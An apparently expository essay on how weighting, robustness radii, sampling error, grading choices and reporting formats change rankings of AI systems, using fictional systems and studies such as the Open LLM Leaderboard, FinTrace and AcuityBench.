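With this measure, a radius of 0.10 means that up to 10% of the weight can move from some scenarios to others. The worst case is easy to find: take the weight from the scenario where the system scores highest and give it to the one where it scores lowest. For A, moving 0.10 from ordinary use to hostile pressure costs 0.10 × (98 − 30) = 6.8 points. Starting from equal weights, the robust scores are:

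| Radius | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 | A |
| 0.06 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 | C |
| 0.10 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 66.0 | B |
| 0.75 | 30.0 | 58.0 | 50.0 | B |

A radius of 0 gives the ordinary weighted mean. At 0.75, all the weight can move to a single scenario, so the result is the worst score. Values in between give a compromise between those two rules, and in this table a small change in the radius is enough to change the winner.

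The ranking depends as much on the reference likelihoods as on the radius. If the buyer starts from the earlier likelihoods of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, A stays first up to a radius of about 0.24. Hostile pressure would have to rise from 5% of tasks to about 29% before another system took first place.

The choice of radius also needs some evidence. If about 8% of the weight in a company's logs has moved between scenarios from one quarter to the next, a radius of at least 0.08 is easy to defend. But past changes are weak evidence about a new kind of attack. Total variation also counts all shifts equally, even though a shift from ordinary use to degraded input may be much more plausible than a shift to hostile pressure. Setting a separate range for each scenario can account for this difference.

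Other distance measures have different limitations. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in its usual form for this purpose, a scenario with a reference weight of 0 stays at 0 whatever the radius. If an evaluator left attacks out of the reference, the calculation would not protect against them. Total variation allows weight to move to such a scenario, as long as the scenario has a column in the table.

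Li's DRO-InstructZero recently applied this approach to evaluating prompts, not to rating finished AI systems. It considers input mixes close to the one used for testing, with closeness measured by a family of distance measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and searches for prompts with the highest worst-case average over those mixes. Li reports a gain of about 25 points on a debugging task when the type of input changed, while performance on an easier task, identifying cause and effect, stayed above 96%. This is encouraging evidence that optimising for nearby mixes need not ruin ordinary results, but anyone rating AI systems this way would also have to show that the worst case was realistic.

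Developers use the same idea in training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to methods that train language models on people's preferences between answers. It uses total variation to measure distance from the training data's distribution, defines the radius as the maximum distance, and tests several radii. Testing several also makes sense for ratings, since a single robust score wouldn't show how the winner changes in the table above.

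### Asking what would change the choice

The methods so far start with what is known, if anything, about how likely the scenarios are, and use it to make a choice. *Robust decision making*, an approach from planning under deep uncertainty, can start with the choice instead. Analysts take an option that looks good, search for conditions under which another would be better, and then ask whether those conditions are plausible.

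Suppose the buyer is leaning towards A. If the other three scenarios are equally common and every failure is equally serious, A is the best choice until hostile pressure makes up about 30% of tasks. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the true share is 2%, 5% or 10%, because A is the best choice at each of them. A company whose staff are the only users might reasonably dismiss 30% as implausible and buy A.

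The choice is harder if failures under attack count 20 times as much as other failures. A is then best only if attacks make up less than about 2.1% of tasks, C is best between 2.1% and 2.8%, and B is best above that. For a public chatbot, the share could fall in any of these ranges, and checking the logs might not be enough to tell which. If 12 of 500 sampled sessions were attacks, the estimate would be 2.4%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

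Even then, the buyer knows to investigate the share of attacks, because a better estimate of it could change the decision. Measuring the exact share of spelling mistakes probably would not. If the buyer has to choose before better data arrive, C is the safest option. With attacks at 1% to 4% of tasks and the same costs, C's weighted score is at most about 4 points below the best, while A's can be more than 5 points below and B's more than 6.

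The evidence on whether the choice of approach matters much comes from environmental planning and is mixed. McPhail and colleagues report that Lempert and Collins (2007) got similar results from maximising expected utility, a precautionary approach and robust decision making based on regret. They also cite Drouet and colleagues (2015), who compared expected utility with the worst-score rule and gamma-maximin and found that the choice could greatly affect the trade-offs decision-makers face.

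Working backwards still requires someone to judge whether 30% is plausible, and a manager who already wants A has a reason to say it is not. The buyer can make a biased answer less likely by asking people to write down the shares they consider plausible before they learn where the winner changes. Adaptive attackers remain a problem, because the plausible share may differ between systems.

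## How much do rankings move when the weights change?

In published tests of AI models, changing the weights has sometimes changed the top-ranked model in more than a third of trials and sometimes in none. The difference depends partly on the models' scores and partly on which weightings the researchers tried. Anyone with a complete score table can change the weights and recalculate the ranking without testing any system again. Most of the evidence below comes from tests of general ability or professional skill, not from stress tests.

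### Changing one weight at a time

The simplest check changes one weight and lets the other scenarios share the rest equally. Outside hostile pressure, the fictional systems A, C and B average 85.33, 76.67 and 72.00. With a weight of w on hostile pressure, their composite scores are:

A = 85.33 × (1 − w) + 30w

C = 76.67 × (1 − w) + 50w

B = 72.00 × (1 − w) + 58w

The *break-even weight* is the value of w at which two systems tie. One of them leads in the other scenarios on average and trails in this one, so

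break-even weight = average lead elsewhere ÷ (average lead elsewhere + deficit here).

A trails C by 20 points under hostile pressure and leads by 8.67 elsewhere, so they tie when hostile pressure has a weight of 8.67 ÷ 28.67 = 0.302. C and B tie at a weight of 4.67 ÷ 12.67 = 0.368. A therefore ranks first below 0.302, C ranks first between 0.302 and 0.368, and B ranks first above 0.368. A and B tie at 0.323, but C is ahead of both there, so their tie doesn't affect first place.

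The same calculation for each scenario shows which weights are worth arguing about:

| Weight that changes | A ranks first while it is | System that replaces A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | above 0.118 | B |
| Degraded input | above 0.045 | B |
| Unfamiliar setting | above 0.143 | C |
| Hostile pressure | below 0.302 | C |

When all weights start at 0.25, A loses first place if the weight on hostile pressure rises by about five percentage points. The weight on degraded input would have to fall by about 20 points to have the same effect. A team with limited time should therefore discuss the weight on hostile pressure before the weight on degraded input.

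This method can miss combinations of small changes. Suppose the team moves weight from the unfamiliar setting, where A leads C by 12 points, to hostile pressure, where A trails by 20. Each percentage point of weight moved reduces A's overall lead by 0.32 points, so moving 4.7 percentage points eliminates its 1.5-point lead. The two weights are then 0.203 and 0.297, and neither has reached the break-even value in the table.

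### Sampling many weightings

Analysts can test combinations of weights by drawing thousands of random weightings, recalculating the ranking for each, and counting how often each result occurs. They usually draw from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces positive weights that sum to 1. Its *concentration*, written α, controls how close to equal the weights tend to be. When α is 1, every possible weighting is equally likely. Higher values keep the weights closer to equal, and values well below 1 usually put most of the weight on one or two scenarios.

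With n scenarios and the same α for each, every weight averages 1/n, and its typical distance from that average is

standard deviation = √[(1/n) × (1 − 1/n) ÷ (nα + 1)].

For four scenarios this is 0.37 when α is 0.1, 0.19 when α is 1, and 0.07 when α is 10.

The *flip rate* is the share of sampled weightings under which the original leader is no longer first. For a table as small as the fictional one, we can calculate exact results without sampling. With four scenarios, the possible weightings fill a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), where each corner represents putting all the weight on one scenario. B beats A only in a region around the hostile-pressure corner, because that is the only scenario in which B scores higher.

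Three edges meet at that corner. Along the edge from ordinary use, only ordinary use and hostile pressure have any weight. A leads by 20 points in the first and trails by 28 in the second, so B wins on 28 ÷ (28 + 20) = 28/48 of the edge. On the edges from degraded input and the unfamiliar setting, B wins on 28/42 and 28/34. The region where B wins is a smaller tetrahedron, and its share of the total volume is the product of the three edge fractions:

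share of weightings in which B beats A = 28/48 × 28/42 × 28/34 = 32.0%.

C also beats A only under hostile pressure, by 20 points, and trails by 8, 6 and 12 elsewhere:

share of weightings in which C beats A = 20/28 × 20/26 × 20/32 = 34.3%.

Multiplying the edge fractions works only when one of the two systems wins in just one scenario. C and B each beat the other in two scenarios, so comparing them requires a longer formula, which puts C ahead in 62.9% of weightings.

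Most weightings that rank B above A also rank C above A. Because the two systems both beat A in the same 28.6% of all weightings, A loses first place in about 38% of them, not the 66% given by adding B's and C's separate shares.

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, extends this count to every rank. Campello and colleagues, who applied it to an index of countries' AI capacity, describe two of its results. The *rank acceptability index* is the share of weightings that put a system in a given position. The *central weight vector* describes the weights that put a system first, which here means the average of all such weightings. With every weighting equally likely, the fictional systems give:

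| System | First | Second | Third | Average weights when first (ordinary, degraded, unfamiliar, hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.2% | 9.2% | 28.6% | 0.30, 0.29, 0.29, 0.12 |
| B | 24.8% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 0.12, 0.14, 0.24, 0.50 |
| C | 13.0% | 71.3% | 15.8% | 0.27, 0.27, 0.09, 0.37 |

The last column is often more useful than the percentages. A typical weighting that puts C first gives the unfamiliar setting only 9% of the weight. A buyer who plans to use the system in several organisations would probably reject that weighting, even though C rarely comes last.

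Kendall's tau measures how far the whole order moves:

Kendall's tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs in reversed order ÷ all pairs).

Three systems form three pairs, so tau can be only 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. The original order of A, C, B stays the same in about 50% of the weightings and reverses completely in 21%. The average tau is 0.31.

The 62.2% figure treats every weighting as equally likely, so it isn't the probability that A is the best system. That assumption isn't neutral, because a scenario entered twice gains extra weight, just as it does with equal weights. If a tester enters hostile pressure twice, the share of weightings in which B beats A rises from 32% to 62%.

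Campello and colleagues also use the SMAA results to build a new ranking of countries. They report that it stays close to the rankings that different weights produce, and they call it more robust. Some of that closeness is inevitable, because they derived the new ranking from those weights. The new ranking can reduce the influence of one arbitrary weighting, but a government can't use it to determine which aspects of AI capacity deserve more attention.

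A flip rate also doesn't measure how much a change of leader matters. When hostile pressure has a weight of 0.31 and the other scenarios share the rest, C replaces A as leader but is only 0.2 points ahead, so a buyer who had already chosen A would lose almost nothing. At a weight of 0.6, A trails the new leader, B, by more than 11 points.

### A leaderboard whose winner often changes

Sha and Zhao ran this kind of experiment on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. They drew 10,000 random weightings of its six benchmarks and recalculated the ranking of 4,576 models for each. They then repeated the exercise with different concentrations. The middle column below follows from the formula for the standard deviation:

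| Concentration (α) | Typical distance of each weight from the average of 17% | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |

When every weighting was equally likely, 23 different models reached first place. In the last row, most weights were between about 12% and 21%, yet the leader still changed in about one draw in eight. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on the leaderboard, because few people could explain why one benchmark deserves 17% and not 20%.

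The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so more weight on mathematics gave models that were better at it a chance to overtake the leader. The number of models also matters, because with 4,576 of them, almost any weighting is likely to suit the strengths of at least one.

The large number of models may make the flip rate look more serious than it is. Sha and Zhao's wider study covers more than 8,400 model evaluations but only about 700 model families, so some new leaders may be from the same family as the old one. A switch between two very similar versions of a model counts as a flip, although it would hardly affect most users.

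Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the weights. To support this, they also tried every set of four of the six benchmarks. The best set had a tau of 0.943 with the full ranking, and the worst had 0.764. These figures support the claim that selection matters a great deal, but they don't show that it matters more than the weights, because the random-weight experiment measured how often the leader changed, while the search over sets measured changes in the whole order.

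### Why other rankings move less

A narrow range of weights can make a ranking look very stable. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models used software tools to answer financial questions. It scored them on nine criteria rather than across scenarios. The criteria included whether the model chose the right tools and whether its final answer was correct.

Cao and colleagues left out each of the nine metrics in turn, and separately gave groups of related metrics equal weight. Kendall's tau never fell below 0.974, which for 13 models means that at most one of the 78 pairs changed order. When the groups had equal weight, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash switched places, but their overall scores had been only 0.004 apart (0.585 and 0.589).

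The gaps were larger at the top of the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.788, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.750 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.737. Opus tied with Sonnet on the correctness of the final answer and scored higher on the other eight metrics, so no weighting of the nine metrics can put Sonnet ahead.

GPT-5.4 is a more serious rival because it gave correct final answers more often than Opus. If the other eight metrics share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.4 ranks first once correctness has more than about 48% of the weight. The tests by Cao and colleagues never gave correctness more than 17%. The high tau therefore shows that the ranking is stable under modest changes to the published weights, but a bank that mainly wants correct answers could easily justify a weight of 50%, which would put GPT-5.4 first.

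Trying every possible weighting would have the opposite problem, because it would include unrealistic ones. For example, the last-ranked model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had perfect scores for using few steps and for not repeating tool calls, largely because it hardly used the tools. It would come first if those two metrics had all the weight. That weighting would count towards a flip rate, even though nobody who needed financial answers would use it.

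Score gaps and close competitors explain more of the movement in AcuityBench, a medical test. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, asked 12 models how urgently patients needed care, on four levels from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department. Half of the 527 cases with one clear answer were emergencies, so emergencies made up half of each model's score. The researchers recalculated the ranking with equal weight on the four levels, and then with each source of cases left out. There are 66 pairs of models:

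| Change | Share of cases removed | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each urgency level | none | 6 | 0.818 |
| Without HealthBench conversations | 47% | 5 | 0.848 |
| Without posts from a medical forum | 34% | 8 | 0.758 |
| Without any one of the three small sources | 4% to 8% | 1 | 0.970 |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last throughout. Opus had an overall accuracy of 85.3%, six points above the second-place model. The models in third to sixth place were within two points of each other, so their ranks could change much more easily. Without the forum posts, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth.

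Removing the forum posts changed the ranking more than removing the HealthBench conversations did, even though the posts had less weight. Accuracy on the posts ranged from 37% to 85%, a wider spread than on any other large source, so they did more to separate the models. Linzmayer and colleagues point out that the overall score reflects the mix of cases in their benchmark rather than the mix a health service would meet.

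Replacing Opus would take a much larger change in the weights. On 44 cases written by clinicians, which make up 8% of the total, GPT-4.1 got 89% correct and Opus got 77%. If the other sources keep their relative weights, GPT-4.1 overtakes Opus only when those 44 cases count for about 48% of the score. Even then, the result would depend on GPT-4.1 getting five more of them right than Opus did.

A small lead can also survive changes in the weights if the leader is ahead everywhere. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, tested AI investment advisers on simulated investors in a falling, a flat and a rising market. These are true scenarios, not criteria:

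| Market | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Personalised fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 62.07 | 61.71 | 60.83 | 61.03 |
| Flat | 57.47 | 57.16 | 56.22 | 51.54 |
| Rising | 47.60 | 47.31 | 46.39 | 45.27 |

DeepSeek V4 scores higher than every other adviser in every market, so it stays first whatever weights the markets have, even though its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is always less than 0.4 points. A's lead over C is about four times as large, but A loses first place in more than a third of weightings because C does much better under attack.

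The weights on the different kinds of adviser score matter more. Gong and colleagues combined investment results, business value and advice quality in six ways, and the same two models led each time. But a ranking by investment results alone would put the fixed rule, which is not an AI model, first, with 64.85 to DeepSeek's 64.09. DeepSeek led overall because its messages scored 81 for quality and the rule's scored 56.

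Correlation between scenarios also matters, since new weights change a ranking less when the scenarios order the systems alike. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well one composite score can represent two scenarios. After putting the two sets of scores on a common scale, they calculate the composite's correlation with each and look at the lower of the two. Whatever positive weights someone chooses, that lower correlation can't exceed

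√[(1 + r) ÷ 2],

where r is the correlation between the two scenarios. If r is 0.96, the limit is 0.99, so one composite can represent both scenarios almost perfectly. In the fictional table, ordinary use and hostile pressure have a correlation of −0.94, and the limit is only 0.18.

The correlation between two tests can change with the set of systems. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores for MATH had a correlation of about 0.5 with scores for MuSR, a reasoning test. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute much of this reversal to differences in model size, because large models tend to beat small ones on both tests. A buyer choosing among similarly capable models may therefore find that the weights affect the ranking much more than they seem to on a leaderboard with many weak models.

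### Weights compared with chance

Sampling error can also reverse a close result. Suppose the scores in the fictional table are the systems' true success rates, and testers measure each rate with 50 new tasks per scenario. If the two systems' errors are independent, the standard error of A's 1.5-point lead over C is about 4.0 points. C would then come out ahead of A in roughly 35% of such tests, even with the weights fixed at 0.25. Drawing the weights completely at random put C ahead in 34% of cases, so sampling error and random weights reverse the result about equally often.

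Running more tasks reduces the uncertainty from chance, but it won't settle a team's disagreement about how important attacks are. With 500 tasks per scenario, chance would put C ahead about 12% of the time, but random weights would still put it ahead 34% of the time.

Chance and the choice of weights sometimes make the same part of a ranking uncertain. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models switch from reporting expert opinion to giving their own view when the prompt asks for one. Their composite score has three main components, weighted 20%, 50% and 30%, plus a bonus for consistency. To estimate the effect of chance, they used a *bootstrap*, repeatedly drawing 104 questions from the original 104, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time.

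The top three models had these results:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.784 to 0.849 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.782 | 0.750 to 0.822 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.781 | 0.749 to 0.820 |

Liu and Ren decline to name a winner because the intervals overlap and the order of these three models depends on the weights. DeepSeek's lead comes mostly from the component with a 30% weight, which measures how much the overall meaning of a reply changes with the prompt. If that weight falls to about 16% and the other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other, the three models are practically tied. The same four models stayed on top under all the composite formulas Liu and Ren tried, including equal weights, so the data support a leading group better than an exact order.

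The intervals are probably too narrow. Liu and Ren collected only one reply to each prompt, so the bootstrap leaves out the variation between a model's replies to the same prompt. It also holds the consistency bonus fixed.

### Weights compared with scoring

Changing how testers mark individual answers can affect a ranking more than changing the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked six of the nine metrics in FinTrace. When Cao and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.949. Two pairs of models switched places, compared with one pair in their weight tests. GPT-5.4 overtook Sonnet for second place, but Opus remained first.

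The new marks also changed how sensitive first place was to the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked correctness more strictly, which widened GPT-5.4's lead over Opus on that metric and lowered the break-even weight on correctness from about 48% to about 28%. A buyer who gave correctness a 40% weight would choose Opus under the original marks and GPT-5.4 under the new ones. Testing the weights and the judges separately would miss this, because both sets of marks put Opus first under the published weights.

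In AcuityBench, the answer format had a much larger effect. The rankings above come from multiple-choice answers. Linzmayer and colleagues also let the models reply in ordinary conversation, and another AI model judged how urgent each reply made the problem sound. Based on the published accuracies, 22 of the 66 pairs of models changed order between the two formats, giving a tau of 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first.

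Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since the top four models in conversation were within 1.3 points of each other. The judge could also misread a reply, although it agreed with human labels about as often as the humans agreed among themselves. But when a model's two answers disagreed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. Some replies to emergencies first suggested calling the doctor and mentioned the emergency department only later.

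The conversational ranking is probably more relevant to someone choosing a medical chatbot, because patients don't ask multiple-choice questions. Reweighting the multiple-choice results could not show that the models become less urgent in conversation.

Scoring can also contain a weight of its own. AcuityBench's accuracy figure treats an underestimate of urgency as no worse than an overestimate. In the multiple-choice test, Opus underestimated urgency in 7.1% of cases and overestimated it in 7.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro underestimated it in only 2.5% but overestimated it in 18.2%. The two models tie when one underestimate counts as much as

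(18.2 − 7.7) ÷ (7.1 − 2.5) = 2.3 overestimates.

Above that ratio, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first of the 12 models. An unnecessary hospital trip wastes time and money, while a missed emergency can kill someone, so a ratio of 3 or even 10 would be easy to defend. Opus kept first place when the researchers dropped entire sources of cases, but would lose it under this change in weights.

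## How should a rating be reported so that people can rely on it?

A report's contents should depend on the decision its readers have to make. Someone choosing one system needs to know which suits the intended use best and how close the runner-up is. Someone excluding unsafe systems needs to know whether each one meets a minimum standard, but not how the ones that pass are ranked. A team tracking one system over time needs that system's scores in the same scenarios at each date, but not other systems' scores.

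A report meant for one decision can mislead people making another. Suppose the old version of the fictional system A scored 98 in ordinary use, 86 with degraded input, 72 in an unfamiliar setting and 30 under hostile pressure, and the new version scores 99, 90, 80 and 20. With equal weights, A's composite score rises from 71.5 to 72.25, which looks like progress to a buyer. But the new version completes a third fewer tasks under attack, and the team responsible for A's security would want to know that first. Ranks are even less useful for tracking a system's progress, since it can drop several places just because its rivals improve.

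### Comparing the formats

The score table itself is the most complete report. The table below shows A, B and C in some shorter formats. The range of ranks and the partial order reuse the experts' range of 0.10 to 0.35 for the weight on hostile pressure, with the remaining weight split equally among the other scenarios.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Composite score, equal weights | A 71.5, C 70.0, B 68.5 |
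| Range of ranks | C first or second, A first to third, B second or third |
| Tiers by lowest score, with 50 or more "adequate" | B and C adequate, A weak |
| Minimum of 40 in every scenario, then composite score | C 70.0, B 68.5, A excluded |
| Partial order | C above B, A unranked against both |

A buyer can see from the range of ranks that A could be the best choice or the worst. The range doesn't show which weights lead to which rank, so a buyer who expects few attacks can't tell that A's third place doesn't apply to them. How informative the range is also depends on which weightings evaluators allow. If they allow every weighting, all three systems can finish anywhere from first to third.

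Tiers are useful when readers need a quick answer or when a test is too imprecise to separate close scores. But a tier boundary can still separate systems that the test can't reliably tell apart. If the top tier started at a composite score of 70, C would get in and B would miss by 1.5 points, even though each composite has a standard error of about 3 points with 50 tasks per scenario.

Evaluators could instead put systems whose scores are too close to separate reliably in the same tier, but this doesn't always produce clear groups. Suppose three systems score 76, 70 and 64, and only gaps of 9 points or more are reliable. The middle system belongs in the same tier as each of the others, but those two are 12 points apart and should be in different tiers.

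### Minimum scores

A minimum score in every scenario works as a filter. A minimum of 40 removes A and leaves C 1.5 points ahead of B under equal weights, but other minimums can give other winners:

| Minimum in every scenario | Systems that pass | First by composite score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or lower | A, B, C | A |
| Above 30, up to 50 | B, C | C |
| Above 50, up to 58 | B | B |
| Above 58 | None | None |

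A filter set at 35 or 45 would give the same result as 40, so the exact number doesn't need defending. But the filter doesn't settle which weights to use, because B still overtakes C once hostile pressure has more than about 37% of the weight.

Using the same minimum for every scenario rarely makes sense, because a system that failed 60% of its tasks in ordinary use would be useless to most buyers. A buyer might ask for 85 in ordinary use and 40 under hostile pressure, and then only C would pass. Tamponi and colleagues similarly say that the loss of performance to tolerate should depend on the setting and be lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

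Chance matters more for a filter than for an average, because one unlucky result can exclude a system. Suppose the scores in the fictional table are true success rates and testers run 50 hostile tasks. With a minimum score of 40, C would fail about 6% of the time and A would pass about 8% of the time. With a minimum score of 50, C would pass only 56% of the time.

Evaluators therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If a system passes whenever its measured score reaches 40, C's 25 successes in 50 tasks are enough. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 40%, a system needs 27 successes. B, with 29, would pass and C would not, so B would rank first even though the minimum and the results are the same. C would pass this stricter test easily with 250 successes in 500 tasks. The stricter test makes more sense for excluding unsafe systems,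 because a developer who thinks it unfair can pay for more tasks.

### Rankings that leave some pairs undecided

A partial order ranks two systems only when one is clearly ahead on the evidence. Dominance is the most cautious version. Suppose the report also covers the fictional system D, which scores 85, 75, 58 and 45. The four systems form six pairs, and dominance ranks only one pair, placing C above D.

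A little agreement about the weights can settle many more pairs. Under every weighting in the experts' range, A, B and C all beat D, and C beats B. That settles four of the six pairs, so the buyer can concentrate on how A compares with B and C, which still depends on the weights.

In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) offer a method for drawing only the conclusions that several measures jointly support. They developed it for classifiers, which are models that sort things into categories, but in a presentation of the work they give robustness as an example of a quality too complex for a single measure.

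The method is called *generalised stochastic dominance*. It considers every way of assigning an overall value, u, to a set of measurements that respects what people know about them. More accuracy must never lower the value, for example. If a measure has meaningful distances, u must respect those too, but if it only has grades such as "good" and "fair", u has to respect only their order. System X then ranks at or above system Y if

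average of u over X's results ≥ average of u over Y's results, for every permitted u.

The *GSD-front* is the set of systems that no other system beats in this sense. Jansen and colleagues say it uses information more efficiently than the *Pareto front*, which is the set of systems left after removing every dominated one.

Suppose fictional system K scores 60 and 80 on two tasks, while L scores 75 and 55. Each scores higher on one task, so neither dominates the other and both are on the Pareto front. But K's better score is higher than L's better score, and K's worse score is higher than L's worse score. K therefore has the higher average value under any scale that gives higher scores more value. The method ranks K above L and removes L from the GSD-front. A system that scores lower than another on every task also ranks below it under this method, so the GSD-front can be smaller than the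 Pareto front but never larger.

The gain comes from treating the tasks as interchangeable. This is reasonable for data sets drawn from one large collection, such as PMLB or OpenML, which Jansen and colleagues use to illustrate the method. It is doubtful for four scenarios chosen to be different, because a buyer may care a great deal whether a score of 30 came from ordinary use or from an attack. Even with interchangeable scenarios, A, B and C would all stay in the front if only the order of scores counted, because A has both the best high scores and the worst low score. If every point were worth the same, only one scale of value would remain, and the systems would rank by their means.

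Jansen and colleagues also want comparisons to account for uncertainty about which data sets happened to be in the benchmark, and to show whether a conclusion still holds when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Any partial order needs these checks, because readers will probably treat the order of any pair it ranks as settled.

### Letting readers set the weights

Another option is to let readers choose the weights. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, a leaderboard for language models from Facebook AI and Stanford University. It measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and users could change the weight on each measure or data set and watch the ranking change. Most of these weights applied to criteria rather than scenarios, though the robustness measure covered typing errors and rewording.

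Dynaboard puts its measures on one scale by estimating how much of each property developers give up for one more point of performance. If they accept half a gigabyte of extra memory use for one point, saving a gigabyte counts as two points. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest. Ma and colleagues rejected equal weights because they would favour tiny, fast models that hardly work.

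Changing the weights changed the ranking in a test of recognising positive and negative opinions. With the default weights, the top three models were DeBERTa, RoBERTa and T5. When a user shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText, a much simpler model, replaced T5 in third place, although FastText's accuracy was 53% and T5's was 73%.

Weights can't express every preference. Ma and colleagues describe an engineer who wants the fastest and smallest model with at least 80% accuracy, which means ranking only the models that meet a minimum score. On their hate-speech task, only DeBERTa and RoBERTa scored above 80 for performance. RoBERTa was faster and used less memory, so it would suit the engineer better, but the default ranking put DeBERTa first. Giving speed and memory more weight would help RoBERTa, but it would also help smaller models that miss the 80% requirement. A minimum-score setting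 next to the weights would exclude those models.

The robustness measure had a flaw that no choice of weights would fix. Models scored well on it if their answers stayed the same when the input changed, so a program that always gave the most common answer scored a perfect 100. In the test of opinions, this program ranked above FastText under the default weights, although it was only 36% accurate.

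Researchers have since applied the idea to LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 136,000 of its votes by topic and built an interface that lets users select and weight the topics that matter to them. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI, so the overall ranking partly reflects what programmers want. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics.

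Jung and colleagues interviewed ten people who tried the interface and concluded that it made the ranking more transparent. But interviews can't show whether the interface helped people choose better systems, which a buyer would want to know.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) presents a leaderboard that re-ranks models according to a user's topics and preferences. For example, the user can ask for a creative tone and a careful treatment of history. Describing preferences is easier than choosing percentage weights, but it makes it harder for anyone else to check how those preferences produced the ranking.

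### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single number is that many decisions end in a single choice. A public body awarding a contract has to pick one bidder, and a formula published in the tender is harder to manipulate in a favourite's interest than an official's judgement of twelve scores. A single number also lets people compare dozens of systems quickly, and most of the public won't study a table.

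A *profile*, which gives a score for each scenario, shows where a system fails and what makes up its total. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 LMArena prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, often between nearly identical replies, so some of the overall ranking was noise that nobody could have seen from the overall score.

However, readers still have to weight the scenarios when they use a profile to compare systems. Someone who sees that A wins three of the four columns may choose A, which counts every column equally and ignores the size of the gaps. Long profiles also produce false alarms. If a team checks 20 independent scenarios for a drop, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

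For most ratings, it seems best to publish both the composite and the scenario scores, with the lowest scenario score next to the composite. "71.5 overall, 30 under hostile pressure" is only slightly longer than "71.5" and would stop a hurried reader from buying A for a public chatbot. Greenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for measurement trees, where a report can show only the upper levels or a single branch and leave the rest for readers who want it.

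### Fixing the weights before testing

An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can often choose which system ranks first. Weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40 on hostile pressure all seem moderate, yet they put A, C and B first, respectively, and a sponsor could plausibly justify any of them. Gordienko and colleagues cite research linking leaderboard rank to commercial adoption, so developers have a financial reason to press for the weight that favors their own system.

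The evaluator can prevent this by fixing and publishing the weights before testing. The scenarios, scoring method, aggregation rule and any minimum scores also have to be fixed by then, because raising the minimum from 30 to 40 after the results are in would also remove A. The plan should also cover how to handle tests that fail to run.

If an evaluator publishes the plan early, developers may neglect scenarios with little weight. An evaluator who worries about this can instead give a sealed, dated copy to an independent body and publish the plan with the results. But if the weights reflect real harm, the evaluator may want developers to concentrate on the scenarios with the most weight.

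Weights fixed before testing can still be poorly chosen, and an evaluator who knows last year's results can guess which weights will favour a familiar system. If someone finds a serious mistake after testing, the evaluator should correct it and publish the results under both the old and new plans, so that readers can see what the correction changed.

Letting users set their own weights is compatible with this, as long as the evaluator fixes a default and anyone who changes it says so. Ma and colleagues advise anyone who quotes a Dynaboard score to also give the weights, the model's rank and the other models' scores. This context is needed partly because adding models can change the rates at which Dynaboard converts memory or speed into points. Those changes also make scores harder to compare over time.

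A more serious problem arises when developers can keep submitting new versions to the same test. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that detailed results can make a benchmark easier to exploit. When one fixed formula determines the score, a developer learns about the hidden questions mainly when a model sets a new record. If many weightings are permitted, many more models can rank first under at least one of them, and each reveals a little about the hidden questions. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by the number of submissions.

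They tested this with an attack on four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the more successful programs by majority vote. The final program often ranked first on the reused questions but never on new ones. These false wins happened in 49% of trials on average when the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record, and in 95% when the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated.

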